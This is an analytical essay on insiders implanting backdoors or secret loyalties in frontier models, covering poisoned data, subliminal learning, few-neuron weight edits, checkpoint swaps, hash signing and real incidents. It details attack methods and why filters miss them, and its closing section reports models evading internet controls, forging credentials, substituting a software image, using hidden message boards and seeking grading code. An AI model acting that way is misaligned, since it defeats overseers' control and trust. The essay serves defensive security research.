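Banerjee and Aarne think post-training data probably gets less rigorous vetting than pretraining data. Other researchers who study secret loyalties suggest that each pretraining document gets less scrutiny, because there are so many. These views can both be right, because the first is about how rigorously a laboratory checks a whole dataset and the second is about how much attention each item gets.

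Suppose a laboratory spends 10,000 hours of staff time checking 10 billion pretraining documents and 500 hours checking 100,000 SFT examples. The pretraining data gets 20 times as much staff time in total, but each document gets an average of less than four thousandths of a second. Each SFT example gets 18 seconds, which is 5,000 times as much.

Neither measure reflects what the reviewers are looking for. Someone may spend 18 seconds checking that an answer is correct and well written without considering that a colleague might have planted it. A pretraining filter that takes almost no time per page may still be designed with hostile websites in mind. Banerjee and Aarne's argument is mainly about this difference in what reviewers expect, which more hours of ordinary quality control would not remove.

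The most useful figure for assessing insider risk is the chance that review catches a particular poisoned item after the point where an employee can add it. No laboratory has published this figure for any stage. Laboratories could measure it by planting test items, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest for filters and Pistillo and colleagues suggest for code review. The results would settle much of the disagreement.

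### Where dataset monitoring works

In dataset monitoring, a language model reads training examples and rates how suspicious they are. This did well in a test by Lamerton and Roger in May 2026. They took 100 random conversations from each of the three datasets in which they had diluted the politician-favoring conversations, and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate each one from 1 to 5.

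| Share of poisoned conversations | Conversations with the top rating | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Lamerton and Roger conclude that monitoring reliably identifies poisoned examples, and note that a single flagged example could be enough to start an investigation. Their percentages measure precision, the share of flagged items that are poisoned. They did not report recall, the share of poisoned items that the monitor flags, but the concentrations allow a rough estimate. The three samples together should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations, and the monitor gave nine of them the top rating, which suggests a recall of about 40%. It also gave the top rating to two ordinary conversations in each sample, or about 2%.

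If those rates held in a dataset of 100,000 conversations with 100 poisoned, the monitor would give the top rating to about 40 poisoned conversations and 2,000 ordinary ones. Only about one in 50 of these would be poisoned, but one person could read them all in a week or two. A recall of 40% is less worrying if the attack requires thousands of poisoned conversations, because the monitor would still flag many of them, but it would flag far fewer for an implant that needs only 35. These are rough projections from very small samples.

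The test was also fairly easy, since the harmful conversations openly encouraged extreme acts. Still, examining the data worked much better than questioning the finished models. Lamerton and Roger tried five simple ways of getting the models to reveal the loyalty, and none worked on any model when the testers didn't know which politician was favored. A laboratory that keeps its training data can therefore find some implants that testing the model alone would miss.

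Ordinary backdoors are even easier to detect. Draganov and colleagues tested two of their filters, the word-frequency filter and the language model, on a dataset in which a rare word activated the backdoor. Both caught every poisoned example without any information about the attack. The language model also flagged 6% of the clean examples, while the word-frequency filter flagged almost none.

### Subliminal learning

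Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attacks might evade monitoring altogether. One reason for concern is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a "teacher" model with some trait produce number sequences, code or mathematical reasoning. They removed anything that seemed related to the trait, then trained a "student" model on the rest.

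Training on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls raised the share of students' answers that named the owl as a favorite animal from 12% to over 60%. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that gave harmful answers also gave misaligned answers, such as calls for violence, about 10% of the time. The filters removed wrong solutions and any that showed signs of misalignment from that teacher's solutions to school mathematics problems, but students trained on the remaining solutions still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

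Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights and the teacher then changes by a small step Δ. The teacher's outputs on any input change by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how much each output depends on each weight. A student trained to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's moves in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's step is Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, or |*J*Δ|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the inputs are about.

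This argument depends on the shared starting point, and the experimental results are mostly consistent with it. Transfer between different models generally failed, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same weights. In open models, the effect was inconsistent even between copies of the same model, and some animal preferences did not transfer at all. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes subliminal learning as apparently brittle. Two other teams, cited in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that the trait disappeared when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

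When the conditions do hold, reading the data seems to help little. Cloud and colleagues put the same number sequences in a model's prompt instead of training on them, and the model's preferences did not change. This suggests that a monitor can't detect the trait by reading the examples, even if the monitor is a copy of the model. Ordinary language can carry such traits too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained models on faithful paraphrases of existing text. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it.

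Laboratories are most exposed when they train a model on data generated by another model that shares its base. To exploit this, an insider would need to tamper with the model that generates the data, but not with the dataset itself. So far, the effect has produced general tendencies, which are easier to test for than a behavior with a secret trigger.

### Inductive backdoors

In an inductive backdoor, the model learns both the trigger and the hidden behavior by generalizing from examples that contain neither. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) introduced the idea. One of its datasets consisted of facts about Adolf Hitler that led the trained model to adopt his persona. Each fact can be harmless on its own. The harmful part comes from what the model learned in pretraining, so the method works only if pretraining covered the person or pattern that the examples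 suggest.

A reviewer who judges one example at a time could approve every item in such a dataset. Considering many examples together makes detection more likely, especially if the reviewer suspects a particular theme. Draganov and colleagues gave a language model a full description of two attacks from Betley and colleagues' work, and it caught all the poisoned examples in both. A filter that compared word frequencies in the data with those in a clean version caught all the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in the other.

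This result qualifies Banerjee and Aarne's statement that they know of no techniques for detecting inductive backdoors. Detection is possible when the reviewer already knows the attack, but a real reviewer usually wouldn't know it. A laboratory could have a model check for a long list of likely themes, but nobody has shown how well that works when the true theme isn't on the list.

### Phantom Transfer

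Draganov and colleagues designed Phantom Transfer to get around the main limit of subliminal learning, the need for a shared base model. A teacher model that favored a particular person, country or religion wrote short answers to ordinary questions, and the researchers removed every answer that seemed to refer to its favorite. Models from several other developers still picked up the preference when trained on the remaining answers. The effect varied a lot in strength. With Ronald Reagan as the target, a Qwen model named him as its favorite in 96% of tests and a newer Gemma model in 6%.

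None of the 11 defenses tried on the data consistently stopped the attack. The table shows how two of them performed on four kinds of data.

| Data | What the filters were given | Examples flagged by word frequency | Examples flagged by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No details of an attack | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Backdoor with a rare trigger word | No details of the attack | 100% | 100% |
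| Two inductive datasets | A clean version of the data; a description of the attack | 100% and 0% | 100% and 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets | A clean version of the data; a description of the attack | 4.3% to 5.4% | 1.4% to 5.8% |

The filters were close to useless, flagging the Phantom Transfer data about as often as clean data. Removing the flagged examples also made little difference. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favorite religion in 66% of tests after the fully informed language model filtered the data, compared with 64% after a random tenth of the data was removed.

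In GPT-4.1 Mini, rewriting every answer with another model cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%, a larger drop than the "marginal reductions" the researchers describe. But the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. A classifier trained on real poisoned examples stopped the attack for one of the four targets. Both methods help in some cases, but no laboratory could rely on them.

The attack is much less practical for someone who controls only a small part of the training data. In the main experiments, all the fine-tuning data was poisoned. When only some of it was, the effect depended on the poisoned share rather than the number of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Someone who contributed 5,000 examples to Olmo 3's SFT mixture would control about 0.2% of it, compared with 40% in those two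 datasets. An employee who runs the program that generates most of a dataset could poison a much larger share.

Draganov and colleagues also created a version in which references to one subject triggered a preference for another. They poisoned half of the 50,000 training examples, and related subjects also partly triggered the preference. This is closer to a conventional backdoor, but the behavior they measured was still naming a favorite. It is unknown whether the method could make a model write insecure code or pursue someone's interests across many tasks.

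Phantom Transfer did not formally test human reviewers or check whether the model's preference survives RL. It therefore shows that a dataset can pass very thorough automatic review and still change a model, but not that an insider could use such a dataset to put a precise, harmful implant into a finished frontier model.

### Testing what the data teaches

If individual examples reveal nothing, a laboratory can train a small model on the data and examine what changes. Egan and colleagues developed a way to find a subliminal trait without knowing in advance what it is. They have the suspect teacher model generate datasets for several different tasks, train a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset, and record how the weights change. A trait of the teacher should affect every copy by a similar amount, while the skills needed for the tasks should vary from copy to copy.

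For each direction of change in the weights, the method in effect divides the average change by the variance of that change across copies. Suppose three copies move 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 units in the direction of the trait and 2, 6 and 10 units in the direction of a skill. The average change is six times larger for the skill, but after the division the trait scores 150 and the skill about 0.6. The researchers can then exaggerate the high-scoring direction in a model and see what it starts talking about.

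The method recovered animal preferences in a model with 7 billion weights, and removing the direction it found suppressed them with almost no loss of ability. But it assumes that the trait appears consistently in all the datasets and isn't needed for the tasks. A trigger planted in only one dataset would not meet the first condition. The method also always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It is therefore better suited to checking a model that generates training data than to checking an individual contribution.

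Other methods also work only for some traits. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared trained models with similar models that had no hidden trait. The test could almost always tell the two groups apart when the trait was a raised probability of one particular word, even without being given the word, but it could neither detect nor identify a broader behavior. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses a model's internal representations to find, before training begins, concepts that separate preferred answers from rejected ones. This method found unwanted patterns in existing preference data, but a pattern present in only a few dozen pairs might be too faint to notice.

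Checking the model that wrote the data may be simpler than any of these. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests that testing the generating model for unwanted traits and tracking where data came from could still work when filtering fails. Banerjee and Aarne also want laboratories to record which model generated each synthetic example. A reviewer could then test that model directly, if the laboratory has kept a copy of it and protected the records against tampering.

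## Choosing, editing and releasing the final checkpoint

Reviewing the training data can't reveal a change made directly to the finished weights. At the end of training, an employee might be able to choose which checkpoint the laboratory releases, alter a checkpoint, or replace it with a different model. These powers depend on different permissions, so a research lead who can favor one candidate may not be able to edit its files. A storage administrator can replace a file without having any say in which model the laboratory releases.

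### The limit of choosing

A choice among *K* candidates conveys at most log₂ *K* bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 32 candidates, that is 5 bits. The Olmo 3 team tried four learning rates during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which gave them 2 bits, or slightly more if they could also average any two of the results.

Choosing among *K* candidates can make a property at most *K* times as likely to end up in the released model. If one training run in a million produced a certain behavior by accident, someone with 32 candidates would have about a one in 31,000 chance of finding it in at least one of them.

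Attackers usually want a much more specific behavior than they could get by choosing among checkpoints. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it takes about 100 bits to specify one six-token command if all sequences are equally likely, and more to specify a trigger as well. Choosing among 32 new candidates in each of four successive rounds would give only 20 bits in total. An employee who can only choose therefore can't write a backdoor into a model, though they might strengthen a general tendency that already varies among the candidates.

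The power to choose matters more if somebody has already poisoned the training data. Hu and colleagues' pretraining implant worked on 24.4% to 83.5% of triggered prompts depending only on the random seed, so an accomplice who picked the model in which it worked most often, instead of least often, would more than triple its success rate. But the accomplice would need to know the trigger and test every candidate with it, which could leave the trigger in the evaluation logs.

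Choosing a checkpoint that scored slightly lower might be easy to defend, because benchmark scores are noisy. If two equally good checkpoints each answer about 80% of 500 questions correctly, their scores will often differ by two or three points by chance alone. A colleague would have little reason to object to the choice, especially if the chosen checkpoint did better on another test.

### Who takes part in the choice

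Commercial laboratories disclose little about how they choose between candidate checkpoints. The researchers who trained the candidates probably narrow them down, other teams test the rest for safety and performance, and executives approve the release. People who never work directly with the weights can influence the choice by deciding which tests to run or how much each one counts.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives some idea of the safety evidence available to the people who approve a model. It includes an alignment assessment, which examines whether a model has harmful tendencies, and describes a review done before the company uses a model internally. The timing matters because a compromised model could act as an agent on the company's own systems before any customer sees it.

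Anthropic also argues in the report that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. This argument is the part most relevant to implants, but it takes up less than a page, while the alignment assessment takes up about six. Anthropic lists as a limitation that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. An implant with a trigger would cause this kind of misalignment, so even a careful committee could approve a compromised model based on the evidence it has.

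### Edits to a few neurons

Banerjee and Aarne treat direct changes to the weights as a lower priority than poisoned data because they expect such changes to be easy to detect. For example, setting many weights to zero leaves the zeros in the file, and adding random noise makes the model's predictions noticeably worse. Developers routinely save checkpoints along with a measure of their prediction error, so a sudden jump would stand out.

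Both examples are crude damage. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a small, precise edit can add a triggered command without retraining the model or noticeably harming its other abilities. The team, all from Microsoft, changed fewer than ten neurons in each of three open models. These neurons had almost no effect on the models' normal predictions.

The researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one part of an 8-billion-weight model. When the trigger was present, the edited model predicted the full command in at least 98.8% of recorded agent sessions, although the researchers used only 23 sessions to make the edit. The same kind of edit worked less well in a 27-billion-weight model, which predicted the command 51% of the time when the edit was made with 23 sessions and 83.7% when it was made with about 2,400.

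None of the edited models predicted the command in sessions without the trigger. One of these tests, on the smaller model, covered 2,169 sessions. As a rule of thumb, when an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is one in 720. An implant that misfired that often would soon be noticed in a product with millions of users, so the tests can't show that such an edit would stay hidden after a wide release.

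The effect on benchmarks was small. The unedited 27-billion-weight model completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks, and two edited versions completed 37 each. Each model attempted each task only once, so the four-task gap could easily be due to chance. The edited versions solved 57.5% and 60.4% of a set of competition mathematics problems from 2025, compared with 61.7% for the original. A laboratory that watched only for lower scores or higher prediction error would probably not notice the edit.

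The success rates need some caution, because the researchers mostly measured what the model would predict at each point in a recorded session instead of letting it act freely. The command also has to fit the format that the surrounding agent program expects. A single edit meant to cover many formats succeeded 26% and 75% of the time in two agent programs used to prepare it, and 40% of the time in a third that was not. An employee who knows the company's own program would avoid some of this difficulty.

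Zeng and colleagues mention employees who can write to a company's weights before release. Such an employee might not need much specialist knowledge, since Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, discovered the attack's central idea on its own in February 2026. The researchers warn that coding assistants can make such attacks easier. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft has not seen any real attackers use the technique.

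### Finding edited weights

A precise edit can still leave visible traces in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) says frontier AI agents can detect the threat, but the published results are more mixed. Zeng and colleagues gave two AI models 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited ones, one at a time. The AI auditors had up to two hours for each checkpoint and could inspect its weights and run it. They had no original copy for comparison and no information about the trigger or the method.

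The researchers also built simpler detectors that look for neurons with unusual weights and tested them on 66 of the same checkpoints. One version used only patterns that had helped the AI auditors, while the other also used knowledge of how the researchers make their edits.

| Method | Edited checkpoints flagged | Edited checkpoints judged clean | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 0 | 1 of 103 |
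| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 47 | 2 of 103 |
| Detector using patterns from AI audits | 32 of 35 | 3 | 10 of 31 |
| Detector also using knowledge of the method | 32 of 35 | 3 | 3 of 31 |

GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 31 edited checkpoints or on 102 of the 103 clean ones. A warning from it was therefore strong evidence of an edit, but the absence of a warning was only weak evidence that a checkpoint was clean. Claude Opus 5.5 did label checkpoints clean, including 41% of the edited ones.

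The best detector caught 91.4% of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. A laboratory with a handful of release candidates could investigate every false alarm at that rate, but a website hosting a million models couldn't. The larger problem is that every edited checkpoint in the test was a variant of one of three models, and the researchers made all the edits with closely related methods. The results don't show how well the detector would find a different kind of edit, or one made by an employee who could test it against the detector first.

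Comparing the weights with a trusted earlier copy is more reliable. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends doing this before every deployment and after every update. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, whereas the edits in the experiment made large changes to a few. If nobody had a reason to change the weights after the earlier copy was saved, any difference is suspicious.

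Such a comparison is much less useful against a secret fine-tuning run, which would also change many weights slightly. Investigators would have to check whether the data and settings in the laboratory's records could have produced the new weights. The earlier copy also has to be trustworthy, so it should be stored out of reach of anyone who can edit the release candidate.

A laboratory could also try to remove an edit without finding it. One older defense deletes neurons that stay inactive on ordinary data, then fine-tunes the model to repair any damage. Zeng and colleagues note that the neurons they edited would be natural candidates for deletion, but they haven't shown that any particular deletion rule would remove the hidden command.

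Banerjee and Aarne were right that saved checkpoints can expose tampering, but the recorded error would not be enough to detect edits this small, so the laboratory has to compare the weights themselves.

### Averaging and merging

Laboratories often combine several sets of weights before release. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) traces the practice to researchers who averaged checkpoints from a single training run because the averaged model performed better on new data. Others later found that averaging separately fine-tuned versions of a model could also improve performance, and that merging models trained for different tasks could combine their skills.

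Suppose *N* models started from the same weights θ, and fine-tuning changed them by Δ₁ to Δₙ. Averaging their weights equally gives θ + (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ) / *N*. If only one model carries an implant, averaging divides that model's weight changes by *N*. The implanted behavior does not necessarily weaken by the same factor, because a neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) measured this for an implant designed to work in merged models. The table shows the implant's success rate when one compromised model was averaged with different numbers of other models.

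| Models averaged | Weight of the compromised model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 33% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 25% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 20% | 4.2% |
| 6 | 17% | 0% |
| 7 | 14% | 0% |

The sharp drop between three and four models suggests that the implant needed a minimum share of the weights to work. The drop may come at a different point in other settings. All the percentages are multiples of 1/24, so the test may have used as few as 24 prompts. The paper suggests that an attacker could strengthen the implant so that it still works when diluted further.

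Averaging two or three models, as the Olmo teams did, would have given little protection against this implant. It would also do little against a poisoned dataset that all the averaged models had trained on, because every model might carry a similar implant and the average could preserve it. Averaging is more useful against an employee who tampers with only one of many checkpoints.

Other results depend on whether the attacker expected the merge. *BadJudge* (2025), a study of models that grade other models' answers, found that merging two models in equal parts weakened backdoors even though both were poisoned. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) prepared a malicious model to pass on its backdoor when merged. The merged model inherited the backdoor and remained useful for ordinary tasks, and none of the three defenses tested was effective.

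An outsider who uploads a model to a public collection may not know what others will merge it with. An employee is more likely to know the recipe, and may be able to set how much each model contributes. Giving a compromised model half the weight instead of a quarter could turn an implant that rarely works into one that usually does. Colleagues would be able to see the change in the recipe, but might accept it if the benchmark scores were good.

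An employee who controls only the recipe has limited power. With three clean candidates and proportions set in steps of 10%, there are 66 possible mixtures, so choosing one conveys about 6 bits. Finer steps would allow more mixtures, but they would all be blends of the same three models. To introduce a precise new behavior, the employee would also have to alter a candidate or add another.

### Swapping a deployed model

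An employee who can replace the model users receive avoids most of the obstacles at earlier stages. They could fine-tune a private copy on as much poisoned data as they liked, without having to get any of it past a filter or into a shared dataset. No later training would weaken the implant. This approach could give the model any behavior the employee knows how to train, including a secret loyalty, rather than the fixed command produced by an edit to a few neurons.

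In a January 2026 research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson argued that swapping a widely deployed model is probably the easiest way to create a secretly loyal AI, given the controls that AI companies seem to have. He suspects that frontier companies test their models for hidden goals but do not reliably stop someone from replacing a model afterward. This is the weakest of the three levels of security that the note describes. The replacement could be a model that never went through those tests, or the approved model with a different system prompt.

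Better tests would not solve this problem, because the attacker can wait until testing ends to make the swap. Davidson therefore calls it purely a matter of information security and suggests spending only about 5% of additional research effort on it, mostly to demonstrate how serious the risk is. The figure is low because machine learning research can do little to help, not because Davidson thinks a swap is unlikely.

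Banerjee had already given a reason for doubt in the earlier essay on secret loyalties, which treats getting a compromised copy adopted as the hard part. An employee would have to tamper with the storage that holds the approved weights or persuade colleagues to adopt the copy, and Banerjee thinks either attempt would probably be caught. Persuasion seems easier to Banerjee, but the copy would have to be better than the current model in almost every respect. Deploying a new model is expensive, so a company is unlikely to do it on one person's recommendation.

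This is a strong objection to open promotion. When someone proposes a new model, people benchmark it and ask how it was trained, and teams that would have preferred their own candidate examine it closely. The objection is weaker against a silent swap, because nobody reviews a model they believe has already been approved. A replacement fine-tuned from the approved model would also give similar answers to most prompts, so users might not notice the change.

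The disagreement is therefore about how well a laboratory protects the path from its approved file to the servers that run it. Davidson's view of current controls is a suspicion, Banerjee's estimate that tampering would be caught is a judgment, and neither cites a test in which a company tried to swap its own model and recorded who noticed. Anthropic's requirement that a second employee approve access to weights would make a swap harder, but the public description doesn't show that the company's servers check which weights they are running.

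Banerjee and Aarne also single out swaps as a concern, though they are confident about detecting crude changes to weights. They consider recording and signing a checksum of the weights the most promising defense.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, commonly 256 bits long. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same number, and changing a single weight produces a different one. With the standard functions, there is no publicly known practical way to make a second file that produces the same number as a given file.

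To detect a swap, a laboratory computes the hash of the exact file it tested and approved. Each server then computes the hash of its own copy before loading it, and does not run the model if the two hashes differ. The check is quick. A model with 32 billion weights takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a machine that reads one gigabyte a second would finish hashing it in about a minute.

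The check has to happen every time a server loads the model. If staff inspect the stored file only once a month, an employee could replace it for a day and then restore the original. The computer that runs the check also needs protection, because someone who controls it could turn the check off.

An employee who can change both the weights and the recorded hash could make them match again. A digital signature helps prevent this. The release system signs the approved hash with a secret key, and servers check the signature with the corresponding public key. The employee would then need the secret key or a way to make the release system sign the wrong file.

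Laboratories often convert approved weights to a less precise format that uses less memory and runs faster. The converted file has a completely different hash, even if the model behaves almost identically, so the laboratory has to sign it too, after confirming that it came from the approved file. Without this check, an employee could alter the model during conversion and still receive a valid signature. A second team can do the check by repeating the conversion and comparing the results, provided that the conversion program gives the same output each time.

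A correct hash gives no evidence that the approved model was safe. Suppose 35 poisoned SFT examples give a model a backdoor, the safety tests miss it, and the laboratory signs the weights a week later. Every server will correctly confirm that it is running the approved model, which contains the backdoor. The hash check would also pass if someone edited the model before the final tests and the tests missed the change.

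Banerjee and Aarne propose signing checkpoints and verifying their origin at each stage of development, which would narrow the periods when an edit could go unnoticed. If the file at the end of SFT has the same hash as the file at the start of reinforcement learning (RL), nobody changed the weights in between. But hashes can't show whether someone tampered with the model during RL, because that stage is supposed to change the weights.

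Zeng and colleagues recommend a signed record of a model's origins, earlier versions and fine-tuning steps. They stress that a signature can show who signed a file and whether it has changed since, but not whether it is safe. If the signer is the attacker, or approves the file without checking it, the signature only makes a compromised model look trustworthy.

### How long the change lasts

An implant added to the final checkpoint goes through almost no further training that could remove it, but it lasts only until the laboratory replaces the model with one trained from scratch. An attacker who wanted the same behavior in every version would have to repeat the edit or swap each time, risking detection each time.

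It is less clear whether an edit would carry over to an update of the same model. When the Olmo 3 team extended its RL run after the first release, a change made only to the published copy would not have reached the new version. A change to the checkpoint from which the run continued could have, but only if it survived three more weeks of training. Whether an edit to a few neurons would survive probably depends on whether the training affects those neurons or activates the trigger.

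A compromised model in use could also influence its successor. If a laboratory trains the successor on the compromised model's answers, subliminal learning might pass on some general traits. Davidson is more concerned about models that do AI research themselves. A secretly loyal model doing this work might tamper with its successors so that they share its loyalty, even if the laboratory later discarded the original model's weights. Davidson expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research.

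## What recorded insider incidents show

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an employee implanting a triggered behavior in a frontier model's weights. Recent news is about experiments, such as the Microsoft demonstration that Pogorelec covered in November. The best-known claim about a real model, the DeepSeek R1 case, involved text on the public web, not an employee. The closest insider cases are an alleged sabotage of training at ByteDance and an unauthorized change to the instructions of xAI's chatbot.

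### Why the lack of cases is weak evidence

Let *q* be the chance that someone discovers a given implant and the public hears about it. If *n* implants exist and these chances are independent, the probability that the public knows of none is (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 10%, five implants would all stay unknown to the public 59% of the time. With the same *q*, someone who thought there was a 5% chance that one implant existed and a 95% chance that none did should respond to the lack of known cases by lowering the 5% only to about 4.5%.

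Nobody knows the value of *q*, but it is probably low for a well-made implant. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that people can already train open models to have secret loyalties that evade black-box audits, which test a model only through its answers. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though that alone doesn't establish that anyone planted the behavior.

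Companies may also not disclose what they discover. ByteDance commented on its case about two months after dismissing the intern, once rumors had spread. xAI explained its chatbot's behavior after users had seen it, and OpenAI disclosed its July 2026 incident five days after the other affected company had reported a break-in. Outsiders might see no sign of a dormant implant, so a company that found one would be under less pressure to disclose it.

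The lack of reported implants is to be expected whether insiders hid them well or nobody tried, so it is not evidence that hidden implants exist. It also doesn't show that laboratories' controls work, because the number of attempts is unknown. It is stronger evidence against crude implants that often misfire, since users would probably have complained about one by now.

### ByteDance and the unstable training runs

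In August 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed a doctoral intern it accused of interfering with model training. The company alleges that the intern tampered with a research project in its commercial technology team in June and July, according to TechNode (2024). The intern has repeatedly denied involvement. ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. No verdict appears to be public.

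The alleged sabotage took place during training, through code rather than data. Wu (2024) cites a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the intern used a security flaw to put destructive code into models shared by the company's staff. Training then became unstable and the results fell short of expectations, but an in-house machine learning team could not work out why. If this account is right, an intern with access to shared files could disrupt other people's training runs.

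ByteDance has not explained which review, if any, should have caught the change, or how it identified the intern. In an internal notice described by the South China Morning Post, the company attributed the sabotage to dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources.

According to rumors in October, the sabotage affected 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called this "seriously exaggerated" and said its large models and commercial projects were unaffected (Rogelberg, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, 2024). The company told the intern's university and two industry bodies about the case, but it doesn't appear to have announced any new technical controls.

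Unlike a saboteur, someone who plants a backdoor wants training to go well. ByteDance's staff struggled to find the cause of a visible problem. A few dozen poisoned examples in a fine-tuning dataset would probably not have caused a problem that they could see.

### xAI and the edited system prompt

The xAI case happened after training. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt that xAI's chatbot Grok used to reply to posts on the social network X. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that a company gives a model along with each user's message, and changing it alters the model's behavior but not its weights. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

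Users noticed the change the same day. Grok replied to dozens of posts, including unrelated ones, with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, as Wiggers reported in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* (2025). By the following evening, xAI had investigated and reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

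xAI already required code review for prompt changes, and it said that whoever made this one had circumvented the process. It did not explain how. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company also did not say what happened to the people involved. xAI promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and began publishing Grok's prompts. Publication helps outsiders detect tampering only if the published prompt is the one the company actually runs.

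The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given the same explanation for biased answers in February. Any changes the company made after that incident did not prevent another one three months later. xAI also did not say clearly at the time whether the May edit caused Grok's comments questioning the Holocaust death toll. So even when the change is a short text that anyone at the company can read, outsiders may not know which behavior it caused.

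The xAI case is a real example of the system prompt swap that Davidson described, and it supports Davidson's suspicion that protection is weak after testing. But it involves only one company, and a prompt is probably easier to change than a file of weights.

### The alleged recording at OpenAI

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that executives used. The engineer entered no plea at the first court appearance and is presumed innocent. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), OpenAI determined that someone had installed the device around September 28, and staff found it on September 30. Prosecutors also allege that the engineer had no authority to enter the room and had used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars.

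OpenAI said it had no indications that the engineer improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). The case is therefore not evidence about tampering with training. If the allegations are true, a member of the product team was able to enter an off-limits room and find out about its use, so a list of an employee's formal permissions may understate what that person can reach. Researchers quoted by DiMolfetta and Croxton in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (2026) want tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

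### The models that broke into OpenAI's own systems

In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, the company's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. No employee is accused of causing the incident. But because OpenAI's research infrastructure also supports training runs, the incident gives an idea of how quickly the company noticed unauthorized changes there.

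OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between the company's agents to May 12. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the agents' message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents obtained administrator access to a server that supplies software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to a test but advised that the test didn't need to stop.

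The server failed on July 4 after heavy use by the agents. Responders only then found that the agents had taken control of it, and they shut it down. Tests resumed on July 7, and agents had a new message board a day later. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its models to the Hugging Face break-in. Part of the failure was that information about the message board had not reached the leaders handling the July 5 response.

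Some of what the agents did resembles the steps an insider might take to swap a checkpoint. OpenAI's technical report describes an attack, starting on July 9, in which an agent replaced a trusted software image in the package server's cache with its own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the substitute. The image contained test software, not model weights, but the hash checks described earlier are meant to stop this kind of substitution.

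On July 13, the agents also obtained a key for signing administrator credentials and used it to create credentials for themselves. The key was unrelated to model approval, but a laboratory that relies on signed checkpoints has to protect its signing key from people and agents working inside its systems. Before the July 5 response, many workloads had shared one credential for the package server. A log entry made with a shared credential doesn't identify which agent or employee acted.

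OpenAI also found that attempts to find hidden files or grading code had become more common during one of the reinforcement learning runs that contributed to the model mainly responsible, and that training had reinforced this cheating. Unauthorized messages between agents had also increased. Nobody is known to have planted either behavior, and OpenAI reports that it identified both trends only in retrospect. A behavior tied to a rare trigger would leave a much weaker trend.

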